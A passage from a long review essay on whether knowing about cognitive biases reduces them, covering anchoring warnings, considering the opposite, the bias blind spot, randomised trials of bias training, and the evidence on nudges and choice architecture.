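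Röseler, Bögler and colleagues also repeated Epley and Gilovich's work in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. They found that anchoring was robust but warnings did not change its size. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists another failed replication, by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021), in its entry *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. A general warning to adjust more therefore probably does little to reduce the effect of either kind of anchor.

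Trying harder to be accurate may fail to reduce anchoring partly because people don't know which direction to adjust their estimates. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, give the example of estimating the number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the number 500,000, the anchor. Someone might guess 520,000 without being confident that the true number is above 500,000. If they then try harder to be accurate, they may worry that they have gone too far and move back towards the anchor. In the paper's experiments, incentives to be accurate moved estimates further from an anchor only when people were sure which side of it the answer lay on.

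Not knowing which way to adjust can't be the whole explanation for why warnings fail. People usually know which way to adjust from anchors they generate themselves, yet the replications found no consistent benefit from warnings about those anchors. In addition, Simmons and colleagues tested incentives, which give people a reason to keep working on an estimate, whereas a warning may not.

### Trying to be fair and considering the opposite

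Some of the best evidence that an instruction can reduce a bias comes from research on the death penalty. In a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Each side found the evidence that agreed with it more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested two remedies for the tendency to rate studies one agrees with as better. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to examine a study's method while imagining that its results had pointed the other way. According to Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), those who tried to be fair were as biased as participants in the original experiment, while those who imagined the opposite result no longer rated the studies they agreed with as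 better.

A second experiment looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a stranger is outgoing might ask what the stranger enjoys about parties, which even a shy person could answer in an outgoing way. Considering the opposite again reduced the bias more than trying to be fair did. Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite both by telling them to and by using materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. The second method is closer to choice architecture than to debiasing, because people do not have to remember what to do.

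The goal of fairness might achieve so little because people can apply a sound criticism only to findings they dislike. For example, a supporter of the death penalty reads a study that found no deterrent effect and notices that it compared states that differ in many other ways. This may be a good criticism, so an instruction to be fair gives the reader no reason to withdraw it, and finding it feels like careful work. But the same reader may have accepted an identical comparison in a study that did find a deterrent effect.

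Asking "Would I object to this method if the result had gone the other way?" exposes the double standard. People then judge the study, which they may do much better than judging their own motives. They also don't have to estimate how far their opinion has shifted their judgment and correct for it. If they find their objection applies equally to both studies, they can change both ratings directly.

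Comparing the two instructions also helps answer the common objection that participants in such experiments do whatever they think the experimenter wants. The request to be fair made the experimenter's wishes more obvious than the other instruction did, but it had less effect.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer used a similar method to reduce anchoring among experts in a real-world setting. Listing arguments against an anchor before giving an estimate weakened the anchor's effect. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the arguments offset anchoring without preventing it. If so, they could push an estimate too far in the other direction when the anchor had little effect.

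The two experiments by Lord and colleagues had about 150 participants in total, split among the different instructions. Mind Hacks reports that considering the opposite "completely overcame" the bias in the death penalty experiment, but a small remaining bias could have gone undetected in groups of that size. The paper's own, safer conclusion is that the strategy corrected bias more than an appeal to fairness did.

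There are also doubts about another well-known conclusion from the 1979 study, that mixed evidence makes people's attitudes more extreme. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes this outcome as real but infrequent. But that criticism concerns changes in attitudes, and the 1984 result described here concerns how people rated the evidence.

### The bias blind spot

People who try to be fair may also fail because they think they are fair already. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people considered themselves less susceptible to various biases than the average American and than their own peers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how this tendency might have affected their ratings. Most still insisted that the ratings were accurate. In three preregistered experiments with 969 people in total,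 Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) also found that people saw themselves as less biased than others.

Students similarly learned something about anchoring from Wilson and colleagues' warnings, but not that it applied to them. They rated how much the ID number had influenced their own answers and other people's, on a scale where 5 meant no effect. The average ratings were 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others. Ratings for other people varied with the type of warning, reaching about 6 among students warned late, but students' ratings of themselves did not.

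Trying to be accurate may even strengthen people's illusion that they are less biased than others. In the experiment with the dinner prize, students who could win by estimating the number of physicians thought the anchor had influenced them less than other people. Those whose prize depended on the rice question thought it had influenced them more. The anchor affected both groups about equally, so trying to be accurate apparently made students feel less biased but did not reduce their bias.

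Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people of higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as other people's, and if anything larger. Some of that gap could be justified, since abler people do avoid certain errors more often. But people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so being modest about one's judgment is evidently not enough to improve it.

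Pronin and Kugler (2007) traced the blind spot to the evidence people use to judge bias. People look at what others do when deciding whether those others are biased, but give more weight to their own thoughts and intentions when judging themselves. If a bias works automatically, even honest introspection will not reveal it.

This suggests warning people about introspection rather than about any particular bias. When Pronin and Kugler taught people that processes outside awareness guide much of their judgment, those people stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. But this result does not show that their judgments became less biased, and West and colleagues' findings give little reason to assume that they did.

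### What people know about their own biases

Still, people can have some idea of when they are biased. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people on 11 classic biases in two studies. After tasks designed to produce biases such as anchoring, participants reported whether and how they thought each bias had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly aware of their biases.

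A correlation of 0.3 means that the reports account for about 9% of the variation in actual bias, and one of 0.45 means about 20%. People therefore seem to have some knowledge of their own biases, though it is far from complete.

A correlation between people's reported and actual bias is compatible with a bias blind spot, because it measures whether the reports rise and fall with the bias, not whether they are high enough. Suppose an anchor shifts three people's estimates by 10, 20 and 30, and they report shifts of 0, 5 and 10. The correlation is perfect, yet all three underestimate their bias, and each could sincerely believe they are less biased than most people.

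Students' reports of their own bias were also partly accurate in Wilson and colleagues' data. Students who reported more influence tended to give higher estimates, with a correlation of 0.26. Those who said the ID number had no effect on them gave an average estimate of 365, which was lower than the averages for the warned groups described above but still well above the average of 219 among students who saw no anchor.

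Like Ota and colleagues' participants, these students may have recognised the influence only in hindsight, perhaps by inferring it from an unusually high estimate. Morris and colleagues also asked for reports afterwards, and their results do not show whether awareness made anyone less biased.

An experiment in *Breaking the Status-Quo* (Bastian, Fredriks and Englis, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Status-quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are even when there are better options. The researchers gave 303 people in the United States three business decisions to make. They analysed the results of 283 people, excluding those who failed attention checks or did not take the task seriously. Of those analysed, 47% had at some time started a business. Before deciding, one group read about the bias and then reflected on past occasions when they had repeated a choice without properly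 considering alternatives. Another group did the same tasks in reverse order, and a control group described drawings of everyday scenes.

Across the three decisions, the control group chose the status quo an average of 0.90 times, compared with 0.56 for the group that read about the bias first and 0.70 for the group that reflected first. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Even allowing for that, the reduction was clear in the group that read first (*p* = 0.001). The reduction in the group that reflected first was only just significant (*p* = 0.047) and would not have been on an ordinary two-sided test. These two groups did not differ significantly from each other. People who had started a business were no more or less biased than the others, and did not benefit noticeably more or less from the exercise.

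This is evidence that a short exercise can change decisions, at least immediately. It is weaker evidence that awareness of the bias changes them. Every treated participant both read about the bias and reflected on it, so the reflection alone may have caused the change. About two thirds of the control group could already pick out the name of the bias when shown its definition, yet that group chose the status quo most often.

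It is also uncertain whether the treated groups made better decisions. Keeping the status quo is sometimes the right choice, and people who have just written about their failures to consider change may reject it too readily. The main experiment had no group that saw the same options with none marked as the status quo. Such a group would have shown how often people chose each option on its merits, which is needed to tell whether the exercise removed the bias or overcorrected for it.

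### When warnings work

The instructions that worked gave people a task that could change the reasons they considered. A death penalty supporter who imagines the opposite result can notice an inconsistency, and an expert who lists arguments against an anchor thinks of arguments they would otherwise have missed. But a student who learns that large numbers inflate estimates gets no new information about how many physicians there are, and can only guess how much to subtract.

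A good procedure is not always enough. Fischhoff advised people to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed plausible, which is very close to considering the opposite, but his warning failed. The advice was part of long instructions that people could read without acting on, whereas Mussweiler and colleagues' experts had to produce a list. Fischhoff's participants also had to reconstruct a state of ignorance they had lost, while participants judging a study of the death penalty could look at its method again. These differences could plausibly explain why his warning failed, though the experiments also differed in many other ways.

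When people have no such procedure and must adjust a number, even warnings as specific as Wilson and colleagues' give them the direction of the error but not its size. Persuading people that a bias affects them personally may make them more willing to correct it, but the evidence on the bias blind spot suggests that willingness alone achieves little.

Considering the opposite could also help readers judge an AI system's explanation. They can ask whether they would find the same reasoning convincing if it led to the opposite answer. This can expose a flaw only if they are able to judge the reasoning. Someone who knows nothing about the subject may find it equally convincing either way.

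## Randomised trials of bias training

Training is a fairer test of whether knowing about biases helps than a brief warning, which people may soon forget. It can last an hour or a whole term and can include worked examples, practice and feedback. But the effect of the knowledge itself is harder to isolate, because trainees usually do much more than learn what the biases are.

### A small average benefit

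*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of bias training with 10,941 students. Across 160 results from 41 of the trials, training reduced students' tendency to commit biases by an average of *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). This means that the average scores of trained and untrained students differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

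If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 56% and 65%. A randomly chosen trained student would be less biased than a randomly chosen untrained student about 57% of the time.

The true benefit may be smaller than reported. Swaryandini and colleagues rated the risk of bias as unclear or high in every trial, so weaknesses in the methods could have distorted the results. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when trials that find no benefit stay unpublished, and questioned how far the learning extends beyond the classroom.

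Training reduced some biases less than others. The review's abstract names the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype, as one that was harder to reduce. In Springer Nature Communities' *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the review, the researchers say confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, was "almost impossible to budge". Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback.

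The same account reports that educational games worked better than lectures, which the researchers described as "like lectures about swimming without ever getting in the pool". Training on a range of biases helped most, according to the University of Queensland (2025). That is a reasonable hint for teachers, but courses that cover several biases may also be longer or better made, and it is hard to separate these explanations by comparing different trials.

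### Games and videos

Some of the strongest results come from a programme funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency that supports research useful to the intelligence services. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which a total of 481 people either played a computer game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character while overlooking their circumstances). The second covered anchoring, representativeness and social projection (assuming that other people share one's own thoughts and feelings).

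In the videos, a narrator defined the biases, actors committed them, and viewers heard advice, such as considering alternative explanations. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, experts in the game explained the biases, and players learned how biased their decisions had been. They then practised on new problems and got immediate feedback. The games also taught formal rules, such as that large samples are more reliable than small ones.

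Morewedge and colleagues measured how biased people's answers were, and separately how well people could recognise examples of each bias and tell them apart.

| | First experiment, game | First experiment, video | Second experiment, game | Second experiment, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in bias, immediately | 46% | 19% | 32% | 26% |
| Reduction in bias, at follow-up | 35% | 20% | 24% | 19% |
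| Recognition score before training (out of 100) | 36 | 35 | 36 | 39 |
| Recognition score immediately after | 59 | 69 | 63 | 74 |
| Recognition score at follow-up | 48 | 51 | 51 | 52 |

The follow-up came after 8 weeks in the first experiment and 12 weeks in the second, and about a fifth of participants did not complete it.

The video improved people's ability to recognise biases more than the game did, although it reduced their own bias less. Recognising a bias is evidently different from avoiding it. But the video did reduce bias considerably, without any practice or feedback. Viewers also heard what to do about each bias, so the video wasn't a test of awareness alone.

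The game's advantage over the video depended on the bias. Three months after training, players and viewers had improved about equally on representativeness (*d* = 1.05 for the game and 1.09 for the video) and on anchoring (0.63 and 0.66). The game did clearly better on social projection (0.54 against 0.14). Perhaps a stated rule is enough when it gives the answer, as it does for many questions about probability, while a habit like assuming that others agree with you takes practice to change, though the anchoring result fits this explanation less well.

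These *d* values measure change from people's own earlier scores, so they are not comparable with the pooled 0.26, which measures the difference between trained and untrained students. A larger problem is that neither experiment had an untrained group, so people might have improved because they had taken a similar test before.

### Practice, example and a stated rule

Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge made the missing comparison in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (2020). They randomly assigned 277 people to play the second game, watch the second video, watch another participant's game live on their own screen, or take a five-minute break. Everyone took a test of the three biases before and after.

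People who only took a break improved slightly (*d* = 0.38 relative to their own earlier scores), compared with 1.52 for those who watched the video, 1.86 for those who watched a game and 2.00 for those who played. After adjusting for first scores, every type of training left people at least 1.27 standard deviations ahead of the untrained group. Although that adjustment makes the difference larger than an ordinary comparison would, having taken the test before explains only a small part of the benefit.

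Yoon and colleagues' untrained group also helps to answer an objection to Morewedge and colleagues' anchoring results. Korteling and colleagues dismissed those results because answers to different anchoring questions agreed poorly with one another. Such inconsistency adds noise, which usually hides an effect rather than creating one. Yoon and colleagues' anchoring questions were no more consistent, but every trained group improved on them and the untrained group did not.

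People who watched someone else play the game did about as well as the players and better than those who saw the video, even though they got no feedback on decisions of their own. The skill of the player they watched made no difference. However, they also saw the game's explanations, which used different definitions and examples from the video's, so better teaching material could explain their advantage over the video group.

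Yoon and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 1,390 people in total, to separate the effect of an example from that of an instruction. Participants estimated the weights of household objects such as a teapot, saw an estimate they believed came from another participant, and could then revise their own. The only rule taught was to average the two estimates. Some people read a paragraph explaining why averaging helps, some watched a five-minute recording of a person averaging estimates with a calculator, some did both, and the rest did neither.

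Reading the paragraph and watching the recording each increased people's use of the rule, and doing both worked best. In the larger experiment, reading had a much stronger effect than watching. Wilson and colleagues' warnings about anchors had not reliably changed what people did. The short text probably did so because "take the average" specifies exactly which number to write down.

A rule like this moves people halfway towards any advice, even bad advice. The researchers found that reading and watching had additive benefits for accuracy when they tuned the advice so that averaging would always help, but they did not report the same for ordinary advice.

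*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, by Aczel and colleagues, compares awareness training with training that adds practice. Two thirds of the 154 Hungarian university students in the study attended a three-hour session. They learned definitions of biases and ways to counter them, and for some biases they also practised spotting the same bias in situations that looked different on the surface. According to Korteling and colleagues, only this practice with analogies had a benefit that remained after four weeks, and only on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring sample size. No single bias showed a significant improvement.

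Awareness has some use, though. Among the people Yoon and colleagues trained, those who became better at recognising biases also tended to show a larger fall in bias, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.42, the highest being for the video. The researchers suggest that recognising a bias may help people see when a strategy applies, but it could also be that attentive people simply improved more at both.

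*Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025) describes an experiment in which drawing attention to people's own bias also seems to have been enough to reduce false memories. In the experiment, 1,026 American Democrats and Republicans read true and invented political news. Those who had first done an exercise about their own bias reported fewer false memories, especially of stories that suited their politics. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who had noticed their own bias during the exercise, but it also appeared among those who had not. General caution about claiming to remember things might explain part of the drop, but it would less easily explain why the drop was larger for stories that suited people's politics.

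### Training the first answer

Theories of fast and slow thinking suggest that training should work best if it changes the answer that first comes to mind. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tested this in *From bias to sound intuiting* with the bat-and-ball problem, in which most people say the ball costs 10 cents when it costs 5.

The training was very short. Right after trying the problem, people read that many answer 10 cents, but that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20 instead of $1.10. They then read that a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 add up correctly. The text gave no equation and no shortcut such as "halve your first answer".

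In a preliminary study of 104 people, 21% solved the original problem. After the explanation, 68% solved a version about a banana and an apple. After a second explanation, people had 6.5 seconds to read and answer a version about pens and pencils, and 54% of those who answered in time were right. The study had no untrained group, but earlier research found that most people keep getting the problem wrong even when they see it repeatedly.

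The main studies included an untrained group and used the two-response method, in which people give a rushed answer and then a considered one. After training, most people's rushed answers were already right, so they had no error to correct. The improvement was still there two months later.

Two things may explain why a paragraph achieved this when so many warnings have failed. First, people already had what Stanovich calls the mindware but had failed to apply it. Boissin and colleagues point out that anyone who went to secondary school has met the algebra involved. Second, the explanation showed people specifically why the tempting answer could not be right and gave them an easy way to check the next one.

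Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, extended the method to the conjunction fallacy (the error in the Linda problem) and to base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is). In an example of base-rate neglect from *Adieu Bias*, a person drawn at random from 995 Americans and 5 French people loves wine and often goes on strike. The description suggests "French", but there are 199 Americans for every French person, so "French" is the better guess only if the description fits French people more than 199 times as often as it fits Americans.

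These studies show that people can quickly learn to solve one type of problem. The training and test problems shared a structure, so someone who had learned to solve the bat-and-ball problem would not necessarily notice a misleading comparison in a mortgage offer. *Boosting debiasing* also reports that a sizeable group remained biased after one session, so the researchers tried repeated training.

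### Retention and transfer

Bias training is useful only if its effects last and carry over to problems that nobody has marked as tests of bias. Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that measured retention at least two weeks after training, or transfer to realistic behaviour outside the training setting. Of 52 studies, 12 qualified. All 12 measured retention, but only one measured transfer.

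Eleven of the 12 trials tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases that interested the intelligence agency. None followed people for longer than 12 weeks. Games usually did better than videos, but the advantage didn't always last. In the first of two experiments by Rhodes and colleagues, four of five games were ahead of a video on the same biases after 8 weeks. In the second, no game was still ahead after 12 weeks. The video was again better at teaching definitions. In a trial by Lee and colleagues, the benefits of a game or a slideshow alone had faded after four weeks, but people given both kept theirs.

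Morewedge and colleagues found some evidence of transfer within the laboratory. Their first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the tests covered six. Eight weeks later, players had improved more on the untaught forms (*d* = 0.65) than on the taught ones (*d* = 0.24), which is surprising if the game's lessons were responsible. Repeated testing may have contributed, but without an untrained group there is no way to tell how much.

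Only one study of transfer met Korteling and colleagues' standard, and it used the same game. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) offered the game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school. The students also worked on a business case in one of their regular classes. A different teacher ran the class, and nobody mentioned any connection to the game.

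Each student played the leader of a motor racing team who had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. The story and the prize money favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph, on a different scale, showed the races without failures. Only a student who compared the two would see that an engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a cold-weather launch in 1986.

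Of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game, 72.2% made the wrong choice, which was to race. Of the 182 who had played it, 58.8% did. Training therefore changed the decisions of about 13 students in every 100, a relative reduction of 19% in the wrong choice. The journal's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* also gives 19%, but one version of the article gives 29%, which does not fit these shares. Korteling and colleagues describe the result as transfer in about 19% of the students and call it marginal. They mistake the relative reduction for a share of students, although the correct share, about 13%, is even smaller.

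This was not a randomised trial, because students chose their own training sessions and the session dates determined who had trained before the case. Keener or more careful students might have signed up early. The trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the training itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues checked by comparing only the 94 students who had trained within three days before or after the case, and found a larger gap (48.0% against 72.7%). That is reassuring, but they had not registered their analysis in advance, and the main result was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.022).

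It is also unclear what the students had learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not significantly more against it. They were no more likely to discuss temperature, which was the key to the case. Training could have made them less easily swayed by the story, or more reluctant to take risks in general. Sellier and colleagues found that differences in confidence did not explain the result, but differences in caution still could. A second case in which the riskier choice was correct would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

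Korteling and colleagues suspect that such training teaches students a "trick", looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and leaves their broader tendency to favour their own beliefs untouched. They may be right, but a trick that students use weeks later, unprompted and on a new kind of problem, would still be worth teaching. It is unclear how many weeks the effect lasts. Of the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That is nine percentage points below the untrained group, but with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance.

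Benefits do seem to shrink as the test moves further from the lesson. Yoon and colleagues' participants were more than a standard deviation ahead of untrained people when tested immediately after training on questions like those they had practised. The HEC students took questionnaires on the bias blind spot and a form of the fundamental attribution error days or weeks after the game, and were ahead by 0.50 and 0.63 standard deviations. Their advantage on the racing case converts to roughly 0.33, not far above the average that Swaryandini and colleagues found. These figures come from different biases and different people, so the pattern is only suggestive. It does fit older findings, cited by Morewedge and colleagues, that weather forecasters, who get prompt feedback every day, judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge.

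### Risk analysts, clinicians and implicit bias

Professionals might need training less than students, or resist it more. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied 56 experts who had helped a European government assess threats such as floods and terrorism, along with 116 master's students. Both groups took tests of confirmation bias before and after about 40 minutes of training, which consisted of a short lecture and the racing case, this time as a group exercise.

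The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risk. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but after training the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second test.

Almost half of the analysts already knew about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students, but this knowledge did not predict how biased people were before the training. People's bias blind spot also shrank slightly after the training, but the people whose blind spot shrank were not the ones whose confirmation bias fell. Asking participants how biased they think they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether a course has worked.

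Research on implicit bias has the same measurement problem. Implicit biases are automatic associations with characteristics such as race, gender or age that can influence judgments unintentionally. Many studies of training measure success with the Implicit Association Test, which infers these associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025) warns that scores on this test predict behaviour poorly and that better scores rarely lead to fairer decisions. In healthcare, most of the many programmes tried against implicit bias have had little reliable effect on clinical decisions.

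That review therefore counted only studies that measured decisions about other people, such as verdicts, grades, treatments and job offers. It found 38, and changes to procedure, such as scoring every candidate against the same criteria, consistently did better than attempts to change people's attitudes or awareness. Most of the studies used simulated decisions, and the review left out biases without a social element, such as anchoring. So it doesn't show whether games like the one at HEC work, since that game taught a method and gave people practice in using it, but it does give reason to doubt that explaining implicit bias to interviewers will make them fairer.

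## Studies that change the decision instead of the decider

Choice architecture avoids most of the steps at which warnings and training fail, because the people choosing don't have to notice a bias, judge its size or keep correcting for it. But whoever designs the choice has to know which option is better, or at least what leads people to choose badly.

### Ways to redesign a choice

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) sorts techniques for changing the decision into three groups. The first changes the structure of a choice, such as how the options are arranged. The second changes only the information about the options, and the third helps people carry out what they have already decided, for instance with reminders. Such techniques are often called nudges, because they leave people free to choose otherwise.

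The best-known structural technique is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries in which the organ donor registration rate was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumed consent than where people had to sign up. Part of that gap arises because people who never thought about the matter count as donors only where the law presumes consent.

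Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, describe several subtler changes. One experiment encouraged shoppers to choose meat substitutes by placing the substitutes next to the meat. Another showed the energy and water use of household appliances as running costs and carbon emissions, and people chose more efficient models.

Designers can also hide information that misleads people. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and hold on to shares that have fallen, although the price they paid says nothing about where the shares will go next. Frydman and Rangel (2014) reduced this bias by making the purchase price less prominent. (Fasolo and colleagues describe the study as highlighting the price, which is the reverse of what its title says.)

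Nudges seem to work even when people know about them. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) cites evidence that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it promotes, not on whether they are told about the nudge or whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

A default can favour a bad option as easily as a good one. In signal detection terms, it makes people more willing to accept an option but no better at telling good options from bad. A form pre-filled with an AI's answer has the same weakness. Comparing options side by side is more promising because it can help people see which one is better, even if the designer does not know.

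### Judging candidates side by side

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) credit blind evaluation with improving the chances of women musicians. A manager considering a colleague for promotion already knows who the colleague is, so the researchers tested whether comparing candidates would help instead. These details come from their 2012 working paper.

In the first stage, 180 people played employees. Each did one task twice, either adding sets of five two-digit numbers or searching for words in a grid of letters. Men and women performed about equally well, and first-round scores predicted second-round scores equally well for both.

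In the second stage, 554 people played employers. They saw each candidate's sex and first-round score, plus a few uninformative details such as nationality, and knew that the average score was 10. Bohnet and colleagues paid them $1 for every correct answer their chosen employee had given in the second round. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10, and could hire that person or someone drawn at random from the pool. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with a score of 9 and the other with 10, and could hire either one or someone drawn at random.

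On the arithmetic task, 65% of employers who saw only the man with a score of 9 hired him, while 44% of those who saw only the woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw the two together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man. The fall from 65% to 3% is too large to be explained by these employers having three options, which lowers the chance of picking any one of them. The reversal appeared only on the arithmetic task, because on the word task scores already mattered when employers judged one person at a time.

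The comparison helped even though nobody told the employers about stereotypes, and a simple model of stereotyping doesn't explain why. Suppose an employer believes that men average 12 at arithmetic and women 8, and predicts a candidate's next score by averaging the candidate's own score with the believed average for their sex. The man who scored 9 then has a predicted score of 10.5, and the woman who scored 10 has a predicted score of 9. An employer who judges them separately against the pool average of 10 hires the man and turns down the woman. Seeing the two together doesn't change these predictions, so the employer should still prefer the man.

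Bohnet and colleagues allow that the employer may learn from the pair of scores that the stereotype is wrong, or may give the scores more weight when comparing the candidates. In their model of learning, however, the employer prefers the woman to a random draw only after coming to expect women to be better than average, and two people's scores are weak evidence for that. The second explanation seems more likely. An employer who looked only at scores would rule out the man and see the woman as equal to the pool, and might then choose her because a known score feels safer than a random draw. Consistent with this, employers who were more comfortable with risk chose the random draw more often.

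A smaller experiment showed that information alone can also remove the bias if it directly answers the employer's question. When employers judging one person at a time knew the candidate's second-round score, which would determine the employer's pay, 35% hired the man for arithmetic and 41% hired the woman. The employers in the main experiment were therefore acting on mistaken expectations, not on a dislike of hiring women for arithmetic.

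The comparison was also unusually easy, because the candidates differed on a single number. Real candidates have strengths that are hard to rank, so a biased employer can decide afterwards which strength matters. No employer saw a man and a woman with equal scores, so the experiment can't show how people break a tie.

### Redesign has not been tested against training

Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments from articles published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 tested a combination. None compared debiasing directly with choice architecture.

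These experiments therefore can't show whether redesigning a decision works better than training the person who makes it. The average benefit of training is about a quarter of a standard deviation, but comparing that with the average for nudges wouldn't settle the question, because the trials may measure different outcomes. A trial of training may count students' errors on reasoning problems, while a trial of a default may count how many employees join a pension plan. A larger effect in the second trial could mean only that joining a pension plan is easier to influence than reasoning errors are.

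The two groups of studies also differ in setting and size. Researchers ran 72% of the debiasing experiments in laboratories, compared with 39% of the choice architecture experiments. The debiasing experiments averaged 232 participants, while the choice architecture experiments averaged 2,254. The review of implicit bias that favoured changing procedures over changing attitudes also compared separate studies. A proper test would randomly assign people facing the same decision to a lesson, a redesigned choice, both or neither, and then test them again months later. Fasolo and colleagues found no study of whether the effects of choice architecture last in organisations.

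They suggest that training suits complex and unfamiliar decisions, while choice architecture suits routine ones where someone has already worked out the best option. The hypothesis is sensible, but they leave it for others to test. If it is right, defaults have limited use against over-reliance on AI, because a designer who knew which of the AI's answers were wrong would correct them.

### How large are the effects?

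Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and found that nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. They acknowledged some publication bias, and calculated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if that bias was severe.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined several models of how unsuccessful results go missing, giving most weight to those that best predicted the published results. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14. Despite the paper's title, the data overall were about as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not, so they neither established an average benefit nor ruled one out. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large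 and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and obtained averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction models assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. With an average near zero, that implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. For the models to be right, researchers must have left many negative results unpublished. Alternatively, few nudges may backfire, while most do very little and some help a lot. The published results alone aren't enough to determine which is true.

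Replication Index then averages only the positive effects that the models imply, and gets 0.26 from Maier and colleagues' model. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an average of positive effects has to be positive, and a government choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers measured the results. The largest effect, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their main dish, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing the difference in amounts by that small variation inflated the effect size. For calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. The blog Data Colada argues that combining such different studies makes the average meaningless.

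Another way to avoid publication bias is to collect every trial an organization ran, published or not. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos did this with two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test such methods for governments, and obtained 126 trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in these trials (from about 17.5% to 19%), compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals (from about 26% to 35%). DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small studies.

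Even the smaller figure may be somewhat too high, because a complete list of trials does not prevent researchers from choosing which outcomes to emphasise. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found statistical signs that reports from the units left out some results that went in the wrong direction. Of the 32 published plans they checked from one unit, 28 did not specify a sample size. They call this evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

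DellaVigna and Linos left out changes to defaults, and most of their trials tested letters and other messages that simplified instructions, gave reminders or compared people with others. Their result is therefore a good guide to the effects of better letters, but not to the effects of automatic enrolment by a government.

### Informing people or restructuring the choice

Maier and colleagues' reanalysis also separated the three groups of techniques.

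| What the nudge changes | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the options | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
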